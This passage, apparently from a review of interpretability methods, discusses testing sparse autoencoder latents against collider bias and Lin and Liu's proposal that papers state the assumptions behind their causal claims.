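| More samples, from 200 to 200,000 | More, as the probe detects more suppressors | Few without correlation, more with it |
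| Larger $k$, from 16 to 1,024 | Does not apply | More, once $k$ exceeds the number of causal latents |

The decisive comparison is between the screened and unscreened probes at zero correlation with many samples. If the unscreened probe selects no more non-causal latents than the screened one, collider bias is too weak to matter in such data. If it selects many more, raising the correlation would show where the screen stops helping. One could also run knockoffs on the same samples, and they should keep the suppressors.

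The experiment would be quick, since training one autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that nobody knows how correlated the features of real models are, and that some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Also, no further computation depends on the synthetic activations, so they can test whether a latent encodes a concept but not whether a model uses it. A follow-up in a real model could change one known concept at a time in the sentences generated by Mueller and colleagues to find out which latents that concept influences.

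### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers often present a successful test as proof of a causal claim without stating what else must be true. They want every paper to do five things:

- state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
- name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
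- list the assumptions behind it in a separate section;
- test each core assumption, or state what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

They read ten well-known papers and found no such section in any of them, though six discussed some assumptions. They also report finding none in a further audit of 30 papers. That audit is much weaker evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed any such section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions.

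In an earlier pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They add that the field's unsettled vocabulary may partly explain this.

Lin and Liu consider the objections that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, that formal requirements are premature, and that such sections would become boilerplate. They answer that researchers who make no causal claim can avoid causal language, and that those who make one already rely on assumptions. The paper appears to have no published reply as of early December 2026. Joshi and colleagues discuss the related view that researchers should judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. That standard may be enough for a probe used only as a detector.

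If a researcher assigns the sentiment of each text at random and 40 latents each pass a separate test corrected for multiple comparisons, she might claim that sentiment influences those latents. She would be assuming that she discarded no texts afterwards and that her favourable and unfavourable texts differ only in sentiment. If inserting the word "delicious" into a neutral text activated half of the latents, the second assumption would be in doubt, and she could claim only that those latents respond to something in how she wrote the favourable texts.
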